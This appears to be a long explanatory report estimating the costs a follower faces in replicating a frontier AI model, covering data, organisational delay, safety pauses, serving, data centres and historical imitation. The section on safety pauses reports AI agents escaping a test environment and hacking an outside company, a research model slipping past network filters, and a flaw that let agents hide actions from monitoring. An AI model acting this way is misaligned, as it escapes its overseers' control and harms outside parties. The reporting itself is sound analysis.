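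Records of how people use a product are harder to replace. Kourabi and Patel say Cursor, which makes a programming tool, could train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources because it had good data from its own users. A newcomer has no users to learn from. Training on a stronger model's outputs can make up for some of the missing data, but it raises its own legal questions.

The law has made books more expensive for followers than they were for Anthropic, which initially downloaded them for free. A follower that bought 5 million second-hand copies at $10 each would own the books and pay $50 million, a thirtieth of what Anthropic eventually agreed to pay.

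Web pages may become harder to collect. More and more sites use robots.txt files to ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away, but Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that crawlers routinely ignore these requests. Some publishers have started blocking crawlers. Medianews' *Nieoficjalnie* reports that People Inc. admits 38 approved crawlers and blocks tens of thousands of others every day. About 300 media companies are also lobbying the US Congress for a law against AI agents that collect content without identifying themselves.

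Lawsuits can have a similar effect. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI with a commercial deal. If Congress passes the law, or if courts decide that training on web pages requires permission, a latecomer will have to negotiate for text that earlier developers copied freely. Under the proposed law, it could still use archives collected before the blocks went up, but these would go out of date. A court ruling could bar it from using the archives too.

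## Organisational politics, coordination and delay

A follower can have the design, the engineers and the data and still lose months because its managers can't agree on who gets the chips. Institutional friction is the extra cost and delay that come from how organisations decide, coordinate and obtain approval. No company reports it, and most of it is already counted under staff and compute, so outsiders have to infer it from the size of an organisation, the cost of lost time, or the history of projects that went wrong.

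### Counting conversations

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers take up the time of the colleagues who teach them, and the number of possible conversations grows faster than the number of people. In a group of n people:

communication paths = n(n − 1) ÷ 2

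If every pair of people is a communication path, ten people have 45 paths and a hundred have 4,950. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express, which makes about 14 million paths.

If every pair of people in a group needs ten minutes a week to coordinate, each person spends 1.5 hours a week coordinating in a group of ten and 16.5 hours in a group of a hundred, which is about two-fifths of a 40-hour week.

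Sensible organisations limit who has to talk to whom. If the hundred people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 450 communication paths within teams and 45 between leaders. Conversation then takes up 4% of the group's time. But any question affecting two teams has to go through their leaders, who may be busy or may both want the same chips.

The formula counts possible conversations but doesn't show how many are necessary or what they cost, so it can't give a dollar figure. A complete recipe also makes many of these conversations unnecessary, because nobody has to debate the learning rate or the data mixture.

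Brooks warned that adding newcomers can delay a project. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, so at least three-fifths of its employees had been there for less than a year, but the company kept releasing new models. Brooks was writing about projects that were already late and hard to divide, and a company that hires ahead of its needs can avoid much of the problem.

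### The price of a lost day

Anthropic's compute spending gives an upper bound on the cost of delay. Epoch AI puts this spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day.

An actual delay would waste much less, because some of a company's machines would keep serving customers through any dispute or failed test. If research and internal use took the same 66% share as in Tom's Hardware's estimate for the first half of the year, they cost about $72 million a day.

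When a research project stalls, Anthropic can use its idle chips to serve customers, because research and customers share one pool of chips and customers want more computing than the company can supply. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in nearly $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers, so the switch could raise its income for a while.

A team that loses its place on the cluster and has to rent replacement time elsewhere at short notice would probably pay a premium, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, though only for the machines it needs.

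The cost of a stalled training run depends mostly on the size of its cluster. At $2 per chip-hour:

| Cluster | Chips | Cost of one idle day |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 1,024 | $49,000 |
| Newcomer in the invented example | 10,000 | $480,000 |
| Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | $4.8 million |

The cost of a delay also depends on when it happens. The newcomer that rents its chips has a budget of $279 million. If it loses 90 days before renting any chips, it pays its hundred engineers about $12 million in extra salaries. If it loses those 90 days while 10,000 rented chips stand idle, it pays another $43 million in rent, and the delay adds 20% to the budget in total. A follower should therefore settle its internal arguments before it signs for the cluster.

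None of these figures includes lost sales. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $184 million a day, so if a late model reduced its sales by a tenth, the company would lose about $18 million a day. Good management also can't remove all of a follower's delay. Epoch AI points out that even a company that instantly understood a rival's innovations would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leaders moved further ahead.

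### Meta's Behemoth

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 with two smaller models, Scout and Maverick, but released only the smaller two. Meta had designed the architecture, owned the code and had already trained Llama 3.1 405B, so it knew far more than most developers following a known design would.

Meta did not have a proven recipe for a model of Behemoth's size. It said it had to discard 95% of the sample answers it had collected for Behemoth's post-training, compared with 50% for smaller models. It also built new software for reinforcement learning.

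Most of the other evidence comes from unnamed insiders. Capital Brief cites a May 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the release had slipped from April to June and then to autumn or later, and that training problems had held back the model's performance. The Journal also reported that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team and that some employees doubted the model was enough of an improvement to release, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*. Nusca (2025) notes that Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

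In July, the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests. The report, which Analytics India Magazine summarises, added that a small group of senior staff were thought to be working on a closed model instead.

The reorganisations are better established. After the delay, Meta split its AI group into a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations, hoping that smaller divisions would move faster (ETCentric, *Meta Restructures AI Ops in Wake of Llama 4 Behemoth Delay*). On 30 June, Mark Zuckerberg put all the company's AI work under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Alexandr Wang chief AI officer (Fortune, 2025). By 20 August, Meta was reorganising again, this time into four units for research, superintelligence, products and infrastructure (Goldman, 2025, *Meta wants to speed its race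 to ‘superintelligence’*).

EMARKETER's *Meta splits AI division, cancels frontier model, and braces for departures* treats the changes to Meta's AI division as a sign of internal turmoil. A consultant in Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* sees them as a deliberate effort to fit new hires into teams.

The reorganisations probably did not cause Behemoth's first delays, which came earlier, but they may well have ended the project, since new leaders had little reason to defend a disappointing model they hadn't built. Most likely, a technical failure led to a political one, but the public evidence doesn't rule out earlier conflicts that made the model worse.

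Computing was probably a small part of the loss. Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters, and Meta said it had prepared more than 30 trillion tokens for the Llama 4 models. If Behemoth was trained on 30 trillion tokens, the formula for final runs gives 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $83 million at 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

The lost time probably cost more. Meta recruited star researchers at very high pay, and the new organisation released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, a year after Behemoth's first internal release date. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote then that rebuilding the team from scratch had caused short-term setbacks, which it believed Meta had finally overcome.

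### Rival teams at Google and OpenAI

Google's researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, in 2017, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Google had a comparable product on sale. Google had two large AI research groups, Google Brain and the London-based DeepMind. It merged them in April 2023, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that a single team would significantly speed up progress. The merged group announced its first Gemini models that December and made the largest, Gemini Ultra, available to the public in February 2024.

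The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind shows that Google's management thought the old structure was slowing the company down. Press accounts based on unnamed insiders describe the two groups as rivals that shared little of their work. But Google had kept earlier chatbots from the public because it worried about wrong or offensive answers, and that caution may explain as much of the delay as the rivalry does. Knowing the architecture wasn't enough, and Google didn't have the recipe for GPT-4, which OpenAI kept secret.

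In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team researching how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had been struggling for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Former employees, speaking anonymously to reporters, alleged that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never kept the promise.

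This dispute shows how groups can come into conflict when they need the same scarce machines. It is weak evidence about the cost of copying, because the team was working on an unsolved problem with no design to follow. A follower that builds one model from a complete design has fewer groups competing for chips, at least until it starts serving customers.

### Two pauses and a shelved model

Safety reviews and pauses differ from other delays because developers usually choose them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development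 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI delayed the largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, until new security rules were in place, after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. It restarted the run on 28 August.

OpenAI has not put a price on the pause, although it says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also says that other AI systems now monitor its most capable models while they use tools in training and evaluation, a continuing expense that adds roughly 20% to the cost of the monitored computing. In the earlier example of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, reinforcement learning cost $562 million, so monitoring would add at most $112 million, or 9% of the $1.2 billion total. The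 actual addition would be smaller because part of the $562 million pays for updating the model, which doesn't need this kind of monitoring.

A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a gap in OpenAI's network filters to consult an outside chatbot. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). The monitoring system flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic shutdown failed and staff were confused about what to do. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff were supposed to pause such activity within 30 minutes unless they could show the alarm was false. In this case, poor coordination delayed a safety measure without speeding up research.

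The two pauses add up to 25 days. Leaving a cluster of 100,000 chips idle for that long would cost $120 million, or 15% of an $800 million run. OpenAI hasn't said how many chips were idle, and it kept other work going, so this is only a guide to the scale.

Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. Its training therefore now counts as an experiment rather than a final run.

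### Whether the pauses bought anything

A developer that pauses alone bears all the losses while its rivals catch up. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

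Supporters can point to specific results from the September pause. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found flaws that nobody had known about. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI fixed the flaws before training resumed on 1 October. These seem to be real gains, and some benefit people outside the company.

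The gains are harder to judge for OpenAI's internal systems. In an earlier review, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

Astra's test results are impressive but don't isolate the effect of the August pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own tests. The company credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, so much of the improvement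 might have come without the pause.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the replacement for the shelved model, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The shelved model would have come out in October, so customers waited only 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade, depending on its exact release date.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found the new model similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. That suggests the extra weeks mainly kept alignment from getting worse. The best comparison would be with GPT-6.1, but OpenAI never released it, so the public can't test it.

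Not all followers face these costs. OpenAI requires the new monitoring during training only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so someone repeating DeepSeek-V3 would have little reason to pay for it. A follower that matched Astra could save money by skipping the safeguards, but its machines might then fail to contain a model capable of serious cyberattacks. The cost of safety work therefore depends more on the model's abilities and the builder's standards than on how much of the design is known.

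### Public grants and consortia

Public projects have different sources of delay. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, built BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. BLOOM was close to GPT-3 in size and general design. France provided about €3 million worth of computing time on its Jean Zay supercomputer. BigScience started work in spring 2021 and released the model in July 2022.

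BigScience's final run took 117 days on 384 chips, or 1.08 million chip-hours. A cluster of 1,024 chips would have done the same work in 44 days, but the project had to use what the grant provided. It spent the other ten months or so on research, data and getting a very large group to agree on matters such as which languages to cover. It had to divide into working groups because 1,000 people have almost 500,000 communication paths between them.

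Universities and companies paid most of the participants, so their time didn't appear in the project's budget. If a thousand people each gave a twentieth of their time for 14 months at $100,000 a year, their labour would have been worth $5.8 million, well above the value of the grant. These numbers are invented, but they show why a compute grant is a poor measure of what a public model costs.

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, 21 months after launching the initiative that produced it. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Training it took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, nearly twice as much as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. Renting the chips would have cost about $12 million at 30% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, but the Swiss public paid for the computing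 through the centre's supercomputer.

Meta had released a model with the same number of parameters, trained on a similar amount of text, almost a year and a half earlier. Not all of that gap was due to friction, because the Swiss team also had to develop its own data recipe to cover many more languages and leave out text from websites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away.

Both consortia finished their models and published far more about them than most companies do. Public projects can carry out large training runs with broadly known designs. It's less certain that they could do so at the frontier, where a project would need to raise hundreds of millions of dollars for one run and might have to ask for more halfway through.

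### Overruns in large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, who has compared the budgets and outcomes of thousands of large projects, finds that planners routinely underestimate cost and time. Computing projects are especially prone to extreme overruns. Most overruns are tolerable, but a minority of projects cost several times what their planners expected.

The small chance of a very large overrun matters a lot for budgeting. Suppose that five projects in six finish 10% over budget and the sixth costs three times its budget. The newcomer with a $279 million budget would most likely spend $307 million, but would have a one-in-six chance of spending $837 million, and the average over many such projects would be $395 million. A company running several projects can plan around the average, but a government with only one needs to decide in advance at what point it would stop.

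Flyvbjerg recommends basing a budget on what similar projects cost, instead of adding up estimates for each planned step. That is difficult for frontier AI because developers seldom publish their original budgets. The known cases are also a biased sample, since failures like Behemoth are more likely to make the news than runs that finish on time.

His comparisons of project types are more encouraging for a follower. Solar farms, which consist of many identical units, overrun much less than nuclear power stations. Repeating a documented training run on rented machines that already work has some of the same advantages. A builder that also has to put up a data centre, recruit a team and win political approval should expect an overrun closer to that of a nuclear power station.

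## Data centres, power and serving the system to users

A follower still needs machines to run its finished model, and their cost depends mainly on how much people use the system. The design also affects the cost, because a model with fewer active parameters does less arithmetic for each token. But an inventor and a follower pay about the same to serve the same model to the same users.

### Serving DeepSeek-V3 to a million people

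DeepSeek-V3's 671 gigabytes of weights fit on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips and 1,128 gigabytes of memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* prices such a server at about $450,000 and gives its maximum power draw as 10.2 kilowatts.

The chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory to generate a token, and one fetch can serve many conversations at once. A server with few users therefore costs nearly as much to run as a busy one.

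Suppose a million people use the model every day and each gets ten answers of 500 tokens. That makes 5 billion tokens a day, or an average of 58,000 a second. If peak demand is three times the average, the servers have to produce 174,000 tokens a second. If each server can generate 5,000 tokens a second while also processing users' questions, the operator needs 35 servers, or 40 with spares. The table prices the servers at $2 per chip-hour.

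| Use | Servers | Rent per year | Rent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 5,000 tokens a day each | 1 | $140,000 | $140 |
| 1 million people, 5,000 tokens a day each | 40 | $5.6 million | $5.60 |
| 1 million people, 500,000 tokens a day each | 4,000 | $561 million | $561 |

Serving a million light users for a year costs about as much as V3's final training run. If the same people start using agents to write software, the rent for the same model is a hundred times as high (last row), because one long programming task can take 500,000 tokens.

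The server's speed is the weakest assumption. Writing 5,000 tokens a second uses only about 5% of the server's peak arithmetic speed, so a skilled team could probably do better, but users who paste in long documents would slow the server down. Halving the speed would double the number of servers in the last two rows.

The 40 servers would also be idle much of the time. There have to be enough of them for the busiest hour, so over a whole day they would produce only 29% of the tokens they could. An operator with research to run could use the servers for it in the quiet hours.

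### What Anthropic spends on serving Claude

Anthropic spent 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026 ($2.38 billion out of $16.29 billion), down from 88 cents a year earlier, according to figures Tom's Hardware drew from the prospectus. Serving costs grew 2.3-fold over that year, while revenue grew 14-fold.

Some of that improvement came from running the models more efficiently. Some probably came from scarcity, because Anthropic had less computing capacity than its customers wanted and couldn't have spent much more on serving them.

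The 15 cents also excludes the cost of reaching customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude through their cloud marketplaces and keep a fee. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue. After the 15 cents, partner fees and marketing, Anthropic had 66 cents of each dollar left.

A follower shouldn't expect margins like these. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so rivals can't undercut it with the same model, whereas anyone with suitable servers can offer DeepSeek-V3. Even at Anthropic, price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

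### The cost of a one-gigawatt data centre

Frontier developers need far more than 40 servers, and their data centres are usually measured in gigawatts. In Epoch AI's May 2026 model, a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year, and servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership.

Epoch AI assumes that the owner is a large American cloud company, that all the servers are Nvidia GB200 systems, and that all power comes from the grid. The gigawatt covers only the computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add 14%, and the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about $590 million a year, or two-thirds of the operating cost.

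To combine the up-front and operating costs, Epoch AI converts the purchase price into equal annual payments, much like a mortgage:

annual payment = purchase price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the number of years the equipment lasts. Epoch AI multiplies the price of servers and networking by 0.24 and the price of the buildings by 0.13. The factor of 0.24 corresponds to equipment that lasts five years at a 6.4% cost of capital, or six years at 11.5%.

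The total is $8.5 billion a year. Spreading $38 billion evenly over five years gives $7.6 billion a year, and adding operating costs brings that to the same $8.5 billion. The match is partly luck, because this cruder calculation leaves out interest and writes off the building much too quickly.

The annual cost depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. It rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years, and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. Electricity makes up about 7% of the $8.5 billion. Most of the cost is fixed once the owner has bought the equipment, so leaving the data centre idle saves little except electricity.

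The cost per gigawatt also depends on which power is counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads. Applying the server figure to a facility's total power would therefore overstate its cost by almost half.

### Renting compared with building

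For the 40 servers in the example, owning costs roughly as much as renting. The servers cost $18 million, and networking adds 23%, the mark-up used for training clusters, bringing the total to $22 million. Owning them costs about $6.3 million a year before staff and repairs, using Epoch AI's factors and electricity price and $14 million per megawatt for the building, compared with $5.6 million a year for renting at $2 per chip-hour.

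Rents can change quickly, though. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much. At $2.60 an hour, the renter would pay $7.3 million, which is more than the owner would pay. In the first section's example, the same increase would add $39 million to the $279 million budget of the newcomer who rents.

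Anthropic rents nearly everything. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026).

Renting on this scale still requires a lot of borrowing, but another company takes on the debt. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes deals in which a specially created company borrows money, buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion. Lenders accept such arrangements because they expect Anthropic and Broadcom to pay. A newcomer with no revenue would struggle to get similar terms, even if it knew how to build the model.

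Suppliers also charge for taking on the risk and for providing capacity quickly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* reports that Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026. That capacity would cost an owner about $30 billion a year at Epoch AI's rate, while Anthropic's spending in the third quarter was already equivalent to nearly $40 billion a year. The comparison is rough because the article doesn't specify which kind of gigawatt it means, and about half of the quarter's spending went on expensive short-term capacity.

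### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Long-term contracts are cheaper per chip, but many require the buyer to pay for computing it may not need. Anthropic's contract with Amazon, for example, sets a minimum spend of $110 billion by April 2036. If Anthropic spends less, it has to pay Amazon the difference, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains.

The agreements with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, differ in that their $120.5 billion is a ceiling, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Either side can leave on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic could therefore be free of both agreements by the end of June 2027. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, it would pay at most $22 billion from December 2026 until then, less than a fifth of the ceiling.

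The table lists the terms Tom's Hardware collected from the prospectus, but uses the higher Google minimum from the November amendment, which Rijo reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount, $ billion | What the amount means | When Anthropic can leave or pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 161.2 | Rent on equipment leases | Only on default |
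| Google | 121.3 | Minimum | If Google commits a serious breach |
| Amazon | 110 | Minimum | If Amazon commits a serious breach |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | Minimum | After a serious breach or missed deliveries |
| SpaceX | 120.5 | Ceiling | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale | 44.6 | Ceiling | If Nscale delivers late or commits a serious breach |
| Lambda | 41.3 | Approximate total | $34.9 billion can lapse if Lambda fails to lease a site |
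| Google and others, for more Google chips | 125 to 150 | Anthropic's estimate | Payments depend on delivery |

Tom's Hardware added up Anthropic's named deals, including one with AMD for more than $20 billion, and got $782 billion to $807 billion. MarketWatch also got a total of up to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions that this figure combines firm commitments with possible spending. Because it adds minimum and maximum amounts together, the total is neither the least Anthropic must pay nor the most it might pay.

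Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion on 2 November. The figure excludes the AMD deal and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for more Google chips because neither has a fixed dollar commitment, as Hindustan Times notes. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the company as saying that $213.8 billion of the total either depends on conditions, such as a supplier's financing, or comes with a right to cancel. The remaining $682 billion or so is harder to get out of.

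These commitments run to 2045 and pay for research, training and serving across all the models Anthropic develops by then, so none of the totals is the cost of a single model. Only $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about half of the $895.4 billion is due before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. The $800 million training run from the earlier example would be about 1% of that first year's payments.

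Anthropic's computing contracts are still a serious risk for it because many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Dario Amodei has said that a developer that buys enough computing for tenfold yearly growth but grows only fivefold could go bankrupt. A follower with no customers yet has even less to base a forecast on, so it would be wise to pay a higher hourly price for a short contract.

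### Shortages of chips and power

Even a builder with enough money can't always get capacity when it needs it. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said in September 2026 that the industry was in "a huge shortage of the power and labor" it needed. Chips also depend on scarce parts. According to Epoch AI, high-bandwidth memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026.

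Export controls add to the problem in China. ChinaTalk estimates that hardware for a Chinese data centre would cost about $4.2 billion, against $5.6 billion for an American one, but would include far fewer units. The Trump administration later allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China in return for a 25% cut of the sales. The effect on buyers is hard to estimate because nobody has published an official Chinese price.

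Electricity limits where the largest projects can go. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts would equal about 90% of Britain's generating capacity, half of France's and a quarter of Japan's. Britain could power a single one-gigawatt frontier data centre with about 3% of its capacity, but a large group of them would strain the grid.

Texas attracts many of these projects because it has plenty of natural gas and fairly light regulation, but it is also the clearest recent example of delay. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the state's main grid, as Cobler reported that day in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (2026). The grid operator, ERCOT, immediately suspended its first group study of large power users. It also stopped giving data centres that draw 75 megawatts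 or more approval to switch on.

*Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that more than 1,800 projects were waiting to connect to the Texas grid and had together requested 474 gigawatts, while demand on that grid has never exceeded 91 gigawatts. Many of those projects will never be built. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* gives the deposit for joining the study as $50,000 per megawatt. A one-gigawatt project can therefore hold a place in the queue for $50 million, which is little compared with the $38 billion cost of the data centre.

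A separate pause on environmental permits began on 21 September and ended by 16 November. The grid pause had not publicly ended by 28 November, 117 days after it began. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains that news reports that Texas had lifted its freeze were therefore true only of the permit pause. ERCOT's audit reports were due by 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners planned to discuss them on 17 December.

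A finished one-gigawatt site left without power for those 117 days would cost its owner about $2.5 billion at Epoch AI's rates, excluding electricity. Few owners would install all their servers before they knew when the power would arrive, so actual losses are probably much smaller.

The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the pause may not apply to sites that generate all their own power, or to those in about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region. Generating power on site would probably make the facility more expensive, according to Epoch AI. A follower that only wants to serve DeepSeek-V3 to a million light users can avoid the pause, because its 40 servers draw about 0.4 megawatts and could go into an existing data centre.

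## What a follower saves by copying

An inventor and a follower pay about the same to serve a given model, so most of what copying saves has to come out of research. The argument that it saves a lot has three steps:

1. Most research compute goes to exploration, and only a small part to final training runs.
2. A follower can find out which of the leader's ideas worked.
3. So a follower can skip most of the exploration and pay for little more than the final run.

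The accounts of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai support the first step. Final training runs took 9.6% to 22.6% of their research compute, which leaves at least 77% for everything else. But that remainder covers more than exploration. Some of it went to generating synthetic data, which a follower has to do again unless someone releases the data. It also includes early work on later models, which someone copying the current model can skip without learning anything from the leader.

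How far the second step holds depends on what the leader reveals. Denain and Wu mention that followers can learn from publications, from rumours, and from studying how a model behaves to work out how its developer built it. These sources reveal successes more often than failures. A follower with the full recipe doesn't need to know about the failures, but one working from rumours will probably repeat many of the leader's mistakes.

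The third step is the most doubtful, because exploration also teaches the people who do it. Engineers who have watched hundreds of test runs know what a healthy one looks like, but they can't write down everything they know. Economists and historians studied this problem in other industries long before language models existed.

### What imitation costs in other industries

In 1981 the economist Edwin Mansfield, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, published the first attempt to measure what copying costs. They collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitating a product cost, on average, about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long.

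The costs covered everything from applied research to launch, including factories, equipment and the start of manufacturing and marketing. For 34 of the products, an imitator had already appeared, so the figures are based on what happened. For the other 14, they are based on the innovating company's estimate.

Imitation costs varied widely around the average. For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as innovation. For about one product in seven, it was no cheaper than innovation. In many of those cases the innovator had a technical lead, often because making similar products had given it know-how that patents don't disclose and rivals couldn't easily get.

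Patents made less difference. The companies' median estimate was that a patent raised the cost of imitating a product by 11%, but by about 30% for prescription drugs. About 60% of the patented products were imitated within four years (Mansfield 1984, in *R&D and Innovation*).

The 65% figure is probably too high for AI. A chemical company and its imitators each had to pay for a plant. If the innovator spent 35% of its budget on research and an imitator skipped all of it, the imitator would still pay the other 65%. Exploration is a much larger share of the cost of developing a frontier model, so an imitator can skip more. This fits Mansfield's finding that research's share of the innovation cost explained much of the variation in this figure between products.

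However, a chemist can buy a rival's product and analyse it, while someone who pays to use a closed AI model sees only its answers. A follower without the recipe may therefore be worse off than Mansfield's imitators. A follower with the full recipe is much better off, because they can copy the training program exactly, for free. The study didn't cover software and is more than 40 years old, so it is most useful as a warning that copying is often expensive even when it is legal and the product is on sale.

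### The bomb that took longer to copy

The best-known evidence that missing know-how makes copying harder comes from nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that tacit knowledge, which practitioners have but haven't written down, is crucial to building these weapons. If every designer retired without training a successor, a country that wanted the bomb again would have to do something closer to reinventing it than copying it.

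The table uses the approximate dates that MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, gives for five national programmes.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help from an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed stolen description |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked on the American bomb |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known attempt to copy |
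| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | A little Soviet data |

Soviet physicists had a diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a spy who had helped design it. They decided to copy it because that seemed safest. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people but eventually needed many times that number. He said later that his team still had to do all the same calculations and experiments.

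Britain had more than 20 people at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and some of them later wrote a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components but didn't know how to make all of them. For example, nobody on the team knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode. The shaped explosives shrank unevenly in their moulds, so the team filled the gaps with PVC tape. An early plan for Britain's atomic research establishment allowed for fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them on weapons.

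Tacit knowledge explains at most part of this. The Soviet Union had to create a plutonium industry in a country devastated by the war, and Britain had less money than the United States and trouble getting skilled staff released from other work. The stolen documents also saved the Soviet team some exploration, because it felt able to pursue fewer approaches in parallel. MacKenzie acknowledges that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which is hard to explain if written knowledge is nearly useless.

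Lawrence Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to Los Alamos's documents but deliberately tried a different material, uranium hydride, and its first two tests failed. These failures are better evidence of the risk of changing a known design than of the difficulty of copying one.

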